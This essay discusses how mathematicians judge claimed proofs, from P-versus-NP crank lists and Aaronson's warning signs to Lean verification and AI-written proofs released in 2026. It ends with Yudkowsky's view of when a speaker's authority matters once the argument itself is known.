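Computer scientists count a method as fast if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this fast. NP is the class of those for which it can check a proposed solution this fast. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem with fast checking also has a fast method of solving it. The Clay Mathematics Institute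 offers a million dollars for the answer.

Until 2016, the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger collected claimed answers to the P-versus-NP question on his website, *The P-versus-NP page* (2016). Of its 116 numbered entries, 61 claim that P equals NP and 49 that it doesn't. One claims both, depending on an axiom, and three claim that the question is undecidable or that one of the answers is unprovable. The other two have no label. At least 49 entries reach a false conclusion if P equals NP, and at least 61 do if it doesn't.

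The entries are mixed. Doron Zeilberger's proof that P equals NP was an April Fools' joke, and he had to write to Woeginger because some readers had taken it seriously. Frederic Gillet announced in October 2013 that P equals NP and added a note the next month that his method does not work, so he is not a crank. In June 2015 Frank Vega announced a proof that the classes are equal, and in February 2016 he announced a proof that they are different, so exactly one of his conclusions is true.

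Refuting one of these proofs can take serious mathematics. In 1986 and 1987 Ted Swart claimed that P equals NP because he could translate a problem much like the van's into a linear program of manageable size, and computers solve linear programs quickly. In 1988 Mihalis Yannakakis proved that every translation with the symmetry of Swart's must grow exponentially, so no repair along the same lines could succeed. Yannakakis's paper doesn't settle whether P equals NP, but Woeginger considered it the only paper in his collection that had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, survived thorough checking by experts and won general acceptance.

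### What refuting a proof leaves open

A proof is a series of steps from premises to a conclusion. If one step is wrong, that proof doesn't establish the conclusion, but another proof still may. This was as true of Fermat's theorem in 1908 as it is today, though it is easier to accept now that the theorem has been proved.

Suppose a mathematician in 1908 thought the theorem 80 percent likely to be true, odds of 4 to 1. The banker would have sent his proof whether the theorem was true or false, so the likelihood ratio of his letter is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Another 620 such letters would not change them either. The failures would have counted against the theorem only if these people would probably have found a proof had it been true, and a banker was not going to find Wiles's proof.

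A counterexample can show that the proofs of a conjecture are wrong without disproving the conjecture itself. The essayist Gwern quotes a case in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller claimed to have proved a statement about when a transformation made of polynomials can be reversed, now called the Jacobian conjecture, and for years many mathematicians treated it as a theorem. In the 1960s Anatoli Vitushkin constructed a transformation that met the conjecture's main condition but couldn't be reversed. The existing proofs would have applied to his transformation too, so they were all wrong. But his transformation was not made of polynomials, so it didn't disprove the conjecture.

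### Confidence without proof

Mathematicians are often confident that an unproved statement is true, and they have better reasons than the number of people who agree. One reason is that they have checked many cases. Before Wiles's proof, computers had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to four million.

Checking cases can mislead, however. In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed a close relative of Fermat's theorem, which implies that no fourth power is the sum of three others. The claim about fourth powers survived for more than two centuries. Then Noam Elkies found a counterexample, published in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest one:

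95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

Nobody was likely to find that by hand. A long record of failed attempts to refute a statement is strong evidence for it only if those attempts would probably have succeeded had the statement been false.

Links to other results can be stronger evidence that a conjecture is true. In 1986, Ribet showed that Fermat's Last Theorem followed from a conjecture about curves that many number theorists already believed for separate reasons. If the theorem was false, so was the conjecture, and a good deal of mathematics that seemed to fit together did not actually fit.

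Most of the case for P being different from NP is of this kind, because nobody can check the statement one number at a time. Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* gives the example of covering a set. Suppose a firm wants to hire the fewest people who together have 1,000 required skills. In 1979 Václav Chvátal showed that a simple, fast method never hires more than ln(n) times the minimum for n skills, which is about 6.9 times for 1,000 skills. Other researchers later proved that a fast method guaranteed to do better by any fixed percentage would mean that P equals NP.

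So the people designing methods and the people proving limits arrived at the same number from opposite directions. Aaronson observes that this happens repeatedly. Problems come right up to the border between easy and hard, but none crosses it, as if an "invisible electric fence" ran between them. If P equals NP, there is no fence, and it's hard to see why so many clever methods stop just short of that border.

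The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled people in and around his field three times on whether P equals NP, and Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* gives all the results. The share who thought P different from NP rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. Much of the rise may come from changes in the questionnaire. In 2002 people answered in their own words, and 22 percent said they didn't know. In 2019 they filled in an online form, and everyone chose a side. Among those who chose a side, the share who thought P different from NP was 87 percent in 2002, 91 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019.

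Of the people in Gasarch's poll whom he knew to have thought seriously about P versus NP, 99 percent believed the two classes were different. Anyone who judged by counting the claimed proofs on Woeginger's list would have leaned toward believing they were equal.

Gasarch also asked those who thought P different from NP to imagine that three eminent theorists knock at 3 a.m., announce that someone has settled the question, and leave without saying which way. About 80 percent said they would still bet that the classes are different. Gasarch himself would switch. He thinks that if P equals NP, someone could find a trick that proves it tomorrow, whereas a proof that they differ is a long way off. Suppose, with invented figures, that he is 95 percent sure they differ, odds of 19 to 1, but thinks a solution is a hundred times as likely to arrive tonight if they are equal. The news would change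 the odds to 19 to 100 and lower his confidence to about 16 percent. His answer is consistent because a statement can be likely to be true but unlikely to be proved soon.

A few serious people disagree with the majority view that P does not equal NP. Richard Lipton, who blogs about the subject with Ken Regan, suggests in *Our thoughts on P=NP* (2020) that the field may have guessed the wrong direction, since many old conjectures stayed open until someone tried the opposite one. Lane Hemaspaandra remarked in Gasarch's poll that if P equals NP, the solution might even come in a paper that at first looks like a crackpot's.

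### Professionals' mistakes

Highly regarded mathematicians produce bad proofs too, not just amateurs. Richard Brent's survey, *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), covers mistakes by such mathematicians and includes several of his own. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for more than a decade before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The theorem is true, but nobody proved it until 1976.

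Kempe's case seems to be typical. Gwern collected many such stories and concluded that mathematicians' proofs are often wrong but their results are usually right. Ralph Boas, a former editor of the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Publishers preparing the collected papers of David Hilbert, perhaps the leading mathematician of his time, found them full of errors. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them, and she could save all the theorems without major changes except in one late paper, which claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Logicians later showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it.

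These are anecdotes, as Gwern admits, and the one about Hilbert came from a mathematician who enjoyed a good story. There are also anecdotes on the other side. Hales mentions a theorem that Waraskiewicz published in 1937 and Choquet generalized in 1944, before Bing found a counterexample in 1948.

The only large count of flawed mathematics papers is not much help. For *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) had an AI system examine tens of thousands of papers from an online repository. It reported errors in 3.6 percent of those in geometric topology and 11.4 percent of those in dynamical systems, but nobody appears to have checked most of its verdicts. Rivin gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1 percent in some places and zero in others. The system also found fault with seven papers by Euler, and it reported that its own attempt to improve on four of them was wrong too. Even an accurate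 count of flawed papers would not be a count of false theorems, since a theorem may be true even if the paper has an error.

If Gwern is right, a plausible reason is that professionals mostly try to prove statements already supported by other evidence, such as worked examples or a fit with known results. That evidence remains when someone finds a hole in the proof. A mathematician who hears that a respected colleague's proof has failed should therefore be less confident of the theorem than when she thought it proved, but she may still think it probably true. The failure of the banker's proof should not change her view of the theorem, because she had no confidence in that proof to begin with.

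### Where the comparison breaks down

The three cases show that people can offer worthless proofs of a statement that is true, false or still open, but not how often each happens. Mathematicians had singled out Fermat's theorem as worth proving long before the banker heard of it. Most unusual beliefs haven't been selected this way, so Wiles's success doesn't show that cranks are usually right in the end.

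Mathematicians can also settle an argument over a proof by formal verification, in which a computer checks each step in a system such as Lean. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a team of its AI agents wrote it in a little under two weeks, closely following Wiles's proof. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician whose job was to produce such a proof by hand, took the email about it for the work of a crank. His first impression of the sender didn't matter, because a computer could check the proof.

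Even this check can fail. Within days, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a bug in Lean allowed a very short and entirely bogus proof of the theorem to pass. This was another worthless proof of a true theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It is not evidence that Anthropic's 13-million-line proof is wrong, but it is a good reason to run that proof through a corrected version.

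Most disputed claims can't be checked nearly as well as a mathematical proof. *crank math and crank people* (2015), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, contrasts mathematical papers, which anyone can read and judge on their own, with conspiracy theories. In 2003 a taxi driver told the writer that a secret cabal controlled the American presidency. The writer asked how George Bush senior, who was surely a member, had lost to Bill Clinton. The driver replied that Clinton was a Rhodes Scholar and that Rhodes Scholars ran the cabal. Since the driver could explain any past event, the writer asked him to name the next Democratic candidate, and he hinted at Wesley Clark, another Rhodes Scholar. The prediction was a fair test, and it failed when the Democrats chose John Kerry, but the driver could no doubt have explained that result too.

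Part of the reasoning about proofs also applies to claims that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. A mistake in an argument for catastrophe weakens that argument, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. Likewise, a bad argument that AI is safe is not evidence of danger.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Landau's students could name the page and line of a mistake, and a competent mathematician who checked would usually agree. People who argue about AI often can't agree on what would count as a mistake. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, complains that the two neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute. If this is fair, it is a serious objection to their argument, but it doesn't show what AI will do.

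An argument about AI can also be partly good. Unlike a proof with an irreparable gap, an analogy or forecast with a weak point may still be some evidence. Finding the weak point might reduce its likelihood ratio from 8 to 2, whereas a fatal mistake would reduce it to 1, meaning it is no evidence. No computer can settle how much evidence is left, so critics and defenders have to argue about it.

Finally, mathematicians could wait 358 years for a proof of Fermat's theorem because nothing terrible would happen if they guessed wrong in the meantime, but Ruth's neighbour has to decide tonight whether to drink the water.

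## How do mathematicians sort claimed proofs from strangers?

Landau had students look for the first mistake in each claimed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that reached Göttingen. Most mathematicians have no such help, and a long proof can take an expert weeks to read, so they leave most proofs from strangers unread. A mathematician who does this saves time but learns nothing about whether the proof is correct or its conclusion is true.

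A mathematician may doubt a proof even if she agrees with its conclusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is confident that P is different from NP. But when Norbert Blum, a German computer scientist, announced a proof of this in 2017, Aaronson said he would bet $200,000 that it would not hold up, according to Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*. Alexander Razborov, whose work Blum had built on, reportedly found an error, and Blum withdrew the proof.

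In the LessWrong post *What is bunk?*, SarahC distinguishes whether a claim is bunk from whether it is true. She calls a claim bunk if it is so likely to be nonsense that people with limited time can fairly decline to investigate it. But she argues that anyone who dismisses a claim because experts ignore it is assuming that a few of them looked at it first, when everyone would rather leave the checking to some other "poor dogged sap." If every expert ignores the claim because the others do, their neglect is not evidence of anything.

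### Aaronson's ten signs

In January 2008 several people asked Aaronson about a paper that claimed a fast way to solve the graph isomorphism problem, which is to tell whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. He hadn't read the paper, and it didn't seem plausible to him. Three readers of his blog thought it looked good. Then its author, a serious mathematician, withdrew the claim because of a bug.

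In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson asked how someone can decide in ten minutes whether a solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He admitted that he would give more attention to Razborov than to an unknown "Roofus McLoofus," but, wary of elitism, he limited himself to signs a reader can find in the text.

| Sign | What it is mainly evidence about |
|---|---|
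| The authors don't use TeX, the usual typesetting program for mathematics | The author |
| They misunderstand the question | Both |
| The method would also prove something much stronger, perhaps something false | The argument |
| The result conflicts with a known impossibility result | The argument and its conclusion |
| "We show" turns into "seems to work" by the end | The argument |
| The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea | The argument |
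| It doesn't build on earlier work | The author |
| It spends pages on standard material | The author |
| It dwells on practical consequences or deep philosophical implications | The author |
| The techniques seem too weak for the problem | The argument |

The right-hand column is not Aaronson's. His list leaves out the author's name, but four of its signs are still mostly clues to who the author is. Someone who doesn't use TeX has probably never worked in a mathematics department, and few people outside one solve famous problems, but typesetting doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. Aaronson names two pioneers of quantum computing who don't use TeX, David Deutsch and Lov Grover.

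A method that proves too much, meaning that it would also prove something false, is a different kind of sign because it can show that the argument is wrong. For example, a person can find a name in a telephone directory with a million entries in 20 steps, by opening it in the middle, ruling out half of the entries, and repeating this with the half that remains. An argument that the search must take a million steps, because each entry takes a step to rule out, is therefore wrong. A reader of Aaronson's blog who reviews claimed proofs that P is different from NP wrote that they usually contain a mistake of this kind. The author counts the possible solutions to a hard problem and concludes that any method must go through them all, although the same reasoning would make some easy problems hard. When the reader pointed this out to one author, the author replied that his reasoning didn't apply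 to the easy problem because a fast method for it exists.

Mathematicians can also reject a claimed proof because it contradicts a known impossibility result, as they do with angle trisections. Aaronson once spent four months proving such a limit, and he could later reject without reading them the papers that claimed to beat it.

Scott Aaronson thinks the decisive sign that a proof is wrong is often that its techniques seem too weak for the problem, though this sign is the hardest to apply. He compares it to being blindfolded by a friend in Boston, driven around for twenty minutes, and told you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown, since a car can't cross an ocean.

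Competent people can apply these signs to the same paper and disagree. A celebrated 2002 paper correctly gave a fast test for prime numbers, but one commenter thought it had no new idea, ignored earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it on first reading. He accepts that a correct paper can fail several of his ten tests and that a wrong one can pass them all.

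### Babai and Enoch

*crank math and crank people* applies a shorter list to two results its writer heard of in one week in December 2015. László Babai, a leading computer scientist, had announced a much faster method for graph isomorphism. Opeyemi Enoch, a Nigerian mathematician, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The writer believed Babai's claim but not Enoch's.

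He gave three reasons for believing Babai. The first was about Babai himself, a known expert who had worked on the problem for a long time. The other two were that the result was believable and that existing mathematics seemed capable of proving it. The writer thought it would be unfair to disbelieve Enoch just because he had never heard of him, so he relied on mathematicians who told him that the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach, and on press reports. One report said that Enoch's students had brought him the problem in the hope of making a million dollars "off the internet." That motive is a poor reason for rejecting a proof, since Furtwängler had wanted the Wolfskehl money. At most it suggests that the students didn't know how hard the problem was.

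Babai's result survived, though not without trouble. In January 2017 Harald Helfgott found a mistake in it, and Babai repaired it within days.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI, and he published the proof in Lean. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, describes the claim as still under assessment on 28 November, although some Lean users had expressed full confidence in it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), based on the same report, adds that researchers had verified the proof earlier that week. If Alpöge's proof is correct, Enoch's conclusion was true, but that does not make Enoch's 2015 proof any better.

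### What a screen can do

Suppose a mathematics department receives 1,000 claimed proofs a year, of which one is right. An assistant checks them for signs like Aaronson's. She passes on 90 percent of the right ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Over a century the department receives 100,000 claims, and her work has these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 90 | 4,995 | about 1.8 percent |
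| Rejected | 10 | 94,905 | about 1 in 9,500 |

If each proof takes a week to read, reading all of them would take about 20 mathematicians working full time. If the assistant screens the proofs first, one mathematician can read the rest. More than 98 percent of the proofs that pass are still wrong, so passing is little reason to trust a proof. The assistant also rejects ten correct proofs a century.

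A second assistant using equally good signs, unrelated to the first set, would raise the share of correct proofs from 1.8 percent to about 25 percent. Real signs overlap too much to produce that gain. For example, someone who has never read the earlier work on a problem is also likely to spend pages explaining the basics.

The last column gives the chance that a proof is right. Throwing a letter away doesn't change the chance that its conclusion is true.

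### Claims that tested the screen

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, announced a proof that P is different from NP. Experts dropped other work to read the paper because he was credible and his approach was serious. Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010) describes how they worked out within days why it failed. Deolalikar had tried to tell hard problems from easy ones by the structure of their solution sets. Ryan Williams and others objected that this structure alone can't separate the two. Neil Immerman found separate flaws in the part using mathematical logic. According to experimentalmath.info's *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011), Deolalikar revised his proof but had still not released the new draft a year later.

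The screening worked here even though the proof was wrong. Nearly all claimed proofs that deserve a reading are wrong, and mathematicians read them to find out which ones are.

Kurt Heegner's proof is one that mathematicians wrongly threw away. He was a German radio engineer and private scholar who published a solution in 1952 to a problem that went back to Gauss. An ordinary whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails. If a system includes the square root of −5, for example, then

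6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

Gauss knew of nine systems of this type in which numbers do break down in only one way, and he thought there were no more. Heegner proved him right, but the experts believed the proof had a serious gap, and Heegner died in 1965 without recognition. Soon afterwards Alan Baker and Harold Stark independently solved the problem. Stark then went back to Heegner's paper and found it essentially correct, with a gap that was easy to fill.

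In 1984 Louis de Branges, a professional mathematician at Purdue University, claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture, a statement from 1916 about how large the coefficients of certain functions can be. He had previously announced results that turned out to be wrong, and his manuscript ran to hundreds of pages, so American experts were slow to read it. A group of mathematicians in Leningrad went through it with him in a seminar and confirmed that he was right. He later announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which other mathematicians did not accept.

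Yitang Zhang was a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had hardly any record and had once worked in a sandwich shop. In 2013 he sent a leading journal a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart, and the referees approved it within weeks. A reader of *crank math and crank people* objected that its writer would have dismissed Zhang as a crank. The writer replied that he had explained why he believed one man and disbelieved another, and that Zhang fitted neither case. Zhang was unknown, but his result was believable and seemed within reach of existing methods.

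A screen based only on names would have passed Deolalikar and stopped Zhang. Zhang's paper was clearly written and built openly on earlier work, so it would probably have passed a check for Aaronson's signs. Heegner's paper would have been harder to judge with any ten-minute test, because the supposed flaw was deep in the argument.

Four famous cases can't show how often screening goes wrong, because correct proofs that nobody ever read remain unknown. People remember Heegner because Stark went back to his paper.

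### A claimed proof that AI cannot be safe

Forrest Landry, a writer little known among AI safety researchers, claims to have proved that nobody can keep advanced AI safe for humans in the long run. He likens his method to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that explains why some equations cannot be solved in terms of roots. An AI safety researcher who read one of his essays replied that it looked "cranky."

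Some of the researcher's reasons would fit on Aaronson's list. Landry called an informal argument a proof, alluded to famous theorems without using their mathematics, and relied on a term that the researcher couldn't find defined anywhere. These are reasons to stop reading, but the researcher also objected to the argument itself. Landry had pointed out that an AI system changes its surroundings in ways too complicated to predict. The researcher replied that the same is true of having a child, and people manage to have children in acceptable ways. If Landry's point proved that safe AI is impossible, it would also prove that having children in acceptable ways is impossible.

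A supporter of Landry answered that Gödel would have failed the same test if he had begun with an outline of his incompleteness theorem, which also says that something is impossible. But Gödel published a proof that other logicians could follow line by line, and the researcher had found no proof in Landry's essay, nor directions to one. The supporter gave a better answer about children, saying that an artificial system, unlike a child, can thrive in heat, toxic chemicals or thin air that would kill people, so its needs may conflict with theirs. This difference is relevant, but it is a new premise that needs its own support.

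The supporter had written seven summaries of the argument, and he reported that each needed long personal explanation before anyone understood it. He recommended spending months on it. The researcher had made clear that he was only reading it lightly and would not go deeper, which is reasonable when an argument takes so long to check and shows so many warning signs. His decision not to go deeper is no evidence that AI can be made safe. The supporter also complained that researchers who merely feel that safe AI is possible aren't held to the same standard of rigour. This complaint is fair, because they haven't proved their claim either.

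### A proof that few people can read

A famous author can get a proof read without getting it settled. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, using each prime only once, and call the result r. Usually r is larger than c. An exception is

3 + 125 = 128

Here 125 is 5 × 5 × 5 and 128 is a product of seven 2s, so r is only 3 × 5 × 2 = 30. The conjecture says that big exceptions are rare. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many sums have c larger than r raised to that power.

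In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a highly respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They ran to about 500 pages and used a theory he had developed that almost nobody else knew. No ten-minute test could have justified ignoring him, but experts who spent months on the papers still could not say whether they were right.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading German mathematicians, spent a week with Mochizuki in March 2018. They wrote that one step in the third paper had a gap that small changes could not repair. Mochizuki works with many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares measurements between them. Scholze and Stix argued that once a reader consistently tracks how the copies correspond, the crucial inequality gives no useful information. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory and merged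 copies that must stay separate.

A journal published by Mochizuki's institute printed the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most number theorists outside his circle still treated the conjecture as unproved. In 2024 Kirti Joshi, of the University of Arizona, proposed a way to repair the argument, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepted it. Mochizuki's position at the journal is a reason not to rely on its approval, but it has no bearing on the disputed step. Scholze and Stix identified that step, so the dispute is at least about mathematics. In 2025 Mochizuki welcomed the idea of translating his theory into Lean.

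### What a computer can check

When Aaronson wrote his list in 2008, he expected readers to suggest that everyone should write proofs that a computer can check. He compared this to recommending seat belts when the patient is already in the emergency room. One commenter doubted that any difficult modern proof could be written in a form that a computer can check.

An editor could now test a formal proof from a stranger without first wondering whether he is a crank. In Lean, a proof has to spell out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules. If the whole proof passes, nobody has to trust the author or a referee about the reasoning. The remaining risk is a bug in the checker, like the one Trail of Bits found.

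Someone still has to read the formal statement to check that it means what the author claims. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an author carelessly defines "prime" to include every odd number. This makes the conjecture trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof even though it proves nothing about primes. Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof, but the reader has to understand every definition the statement uses.

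An author can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. This is useful when a proof relies on an established theorem that nobody has formalized, but someone could also assume the hardest part of a conjecture and easily "prove" the rest. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this is easy to detect.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize, together with a Lean version. The next month, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't match, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) recounts. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two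 different proofs. If so, people who study the paper to understand the verified proof are studying a different proof.

### Proofs written by machines

OpenAI's first big claim about unsolved problems was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, one of its managers, announced that its GPT-5 model had solved ten of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, he had misread a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who calls a problem "open" if he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published.

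Anyone who then treated OpenAI as the Americans had treated de Branges would have ignored a later, correct announcement. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted this conjecture in a few pages. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, reports that human experts checked the argument and found it correct, but adds that people hear much less about the hundreds of problems the model failed to solve. Within days a team at Google DeepMind announced that its own system had settled nine more Erdős problems, with complete proofs in Lean.

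The refutation of Erdős's conjecture used advanced number theory that nobody had fully formalized. According to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced on 26 June that he had guided ChatGPT to a Lean version of the proof "assuming nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics."

Most of the later results have been checked less. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the panel of mathematicians advising it on the release had not endorsed the results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument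 in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI corrected 14 more, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and a company representative said that it had released about half of the results without full verification.

By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish a list of the problems its model could not solve. The list would show how often the model succeeds, though readers can check any particular proof without it.

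The usual signs help little with manuscripts like these. A language model can produce perfect TeX and a long list of references whether its proof is right or wrong, so a tidy paper no longer suggests that its author is a professional mathematician. Bad writing is also a poor guide now. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had mailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that as an editor he would have put it "straight into the bin," but neither man claimed to have found a mistake.

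Mathematicians still have work to do when a proof is correct but nobody understands it. One of the October manuscripts claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another problem with a million-dollar prize. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, says the result simplifies his research, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. 72news.ru reported that nobody had yet verified it.

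Later in October OpenAI announced that it had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow some computations must be. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the scientists who proposed the hypothesis agreed to help examine the refutation. The company also claimed progress on another million-dollar problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe particles. Its 1,147-page proof remained with a committee of five physicists, who said they would like to be convinced it is correct before they release it, so outsiders can't judge it until then.

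These results also cast doubt on one of the blogger's arguments against Enoch, that existing mathematics was not up to the task. In June 2026 a writer on Computational Complexity (2026) argued that any proof that P differs from NP will come from the right intuitive approach, not a formalistic one. He complained that he couldn't get an AI to write a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a version of the problem about computing with polynomials, open since 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both came with Lean proofs and that Anthropic's had passed three independently written checkers, although no full review by human mathematicians was on record.

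The new result doesn't settle whether P equals NP. But Aaronson, who had offered to bet $200,000 against Blum's proof, said he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ might not be far off. Someone who receives such a proof next year should still expect it to be wrong, though with somewhat less confidence than in 2017.

### The charge of being a shill

Some people reject the machine-written proofs by attacking the mathematicians who accept them. In *On hope*, Aaronson (2026) describes the comments he received after writing about the Erdős results. Some commenters called him a dupe and a "shameless shill for the AI companies", and said that his public criticism of those companies was a smokescreen. They claimed that the AI had produced only garbage, in which human mathematicians had found a few things they could call proofs. When Aaronson pressed them, they added that none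 of these people were real mathematicians, not even Timothy Gowers, who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The companies have a motive to exaggerate. *About that Erdős problem*, in the sceptical newsletter Silicon Reckoner, points out that OpenAI made the May announcement while preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to be careful about which results the company chooses to announce and how it describes them, as Weil's mistake had already shown. But independent experts have read the short proof and a computer has since checked it from the axioms, so the company's motives don't give us a reason to doubt it, and it would still be correct even if OpenAI were secretly paying Aaronson and Gowers.

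The same commenters also said that Erdős's problems are trivial puzzles and that AI will never touch the deep parts of mathematics. Lean can't settle how important a problem is, and mathematicians disagreed about the value of Erdős's problems long before any AI solved one. But people can test the prediction about deep mathematics, and it has already failed if Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up.

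## When does it matter who is making the argument?

Once a computer has checked a proof, nobody needs to know who wrote it. Few arguments outside mathematics come with such a check. People usually hear only part of an argument or can't fully judge it, so it can be reasonable to ask who is making it and what that person wants.

### Four speakers

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a man named Arthur who listens to four people. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, make equally surprising statements about rocks and give no reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's statement is 90 percent likely to be true and Charles's 10 percent. David and Ernie make surprising statements about physics, and each gives what he says is his best explanation. David's is detailed and includes references, while Ernie's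 needs several leaps of faith. Arthur thinks David's statement is 90 percent likely to be true and Ernie's 10 percent.

Arthur then asks Barry and Charles for their full technical cases, which turn out to be equally good, with references that check out. He also asks David and Ernie for their credentials, which are about the same. Yudkowsky thinks Arthur should now believe Barry, the geologist, hardly more than Charles, the delinquent, because he can judge their arguments directly. But Arthur should still believe David far more than Ernie, whatever credentials they share, because David's argument is good and Ernie's is bad.

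Yudkowsky explains this by screening off, which happens when one piece of information makes another irrelevant. In his example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 percent, whether or not it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

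He draws a similar chain for experts. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who come across those arguments tend to accept the claim:

truth → argument → expert's opinion

An expert's opinion is evidence because it suggests that a good argument exists. A listener who already has the argument doesn't need the hint:

P(true | argument, expert's opinion) = P(true | argument)

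Suppose, with invented figures, that good arguments exist for 80 percent of the true claims in some field and 10 percent of the false ones. An expert endorses 90 percent of the claims that have a good argument and 20 percent of those that don't. She endorses 76 percent of true claims and 27 percent of false ones, so her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, compared with 80 / 10, or 8, for a good argument. Someone who has seen the argument learns nothing more from her endorsement, because she endorses 90 percent of the claims with good arguments whether they are true or false.

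### When the speaker still matters

Arthur can ignore who is speaking only if he has the whole argument and knows enough to judge it. Otherwise, Yudkowsky writes, technical arguments are "just impressive noises," and Arthur has to rely on what he knows about the speaker.

Both conditions often fail. The economist Robin Hanson commented on the essay that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience that can follow it, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. If so, the speaker's opinion still carries information about the reasons left out.

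Listeners also overrate their own ability to judge. In 2024 another reader, who had listened to many cranks, wrote that the popular ones tend to beat experts in debate because they explain things better, get more practice, and speak to an audience that wrongly believes it can follow the technical points. One flaw can ruin an argument, and a listener who checks only part of it may miss the flaw. Yudkowsky had thought that people generally trust authority too much when they can partly judge the argument. The reader thinks that many people now trust authority too little, though neither offers data.

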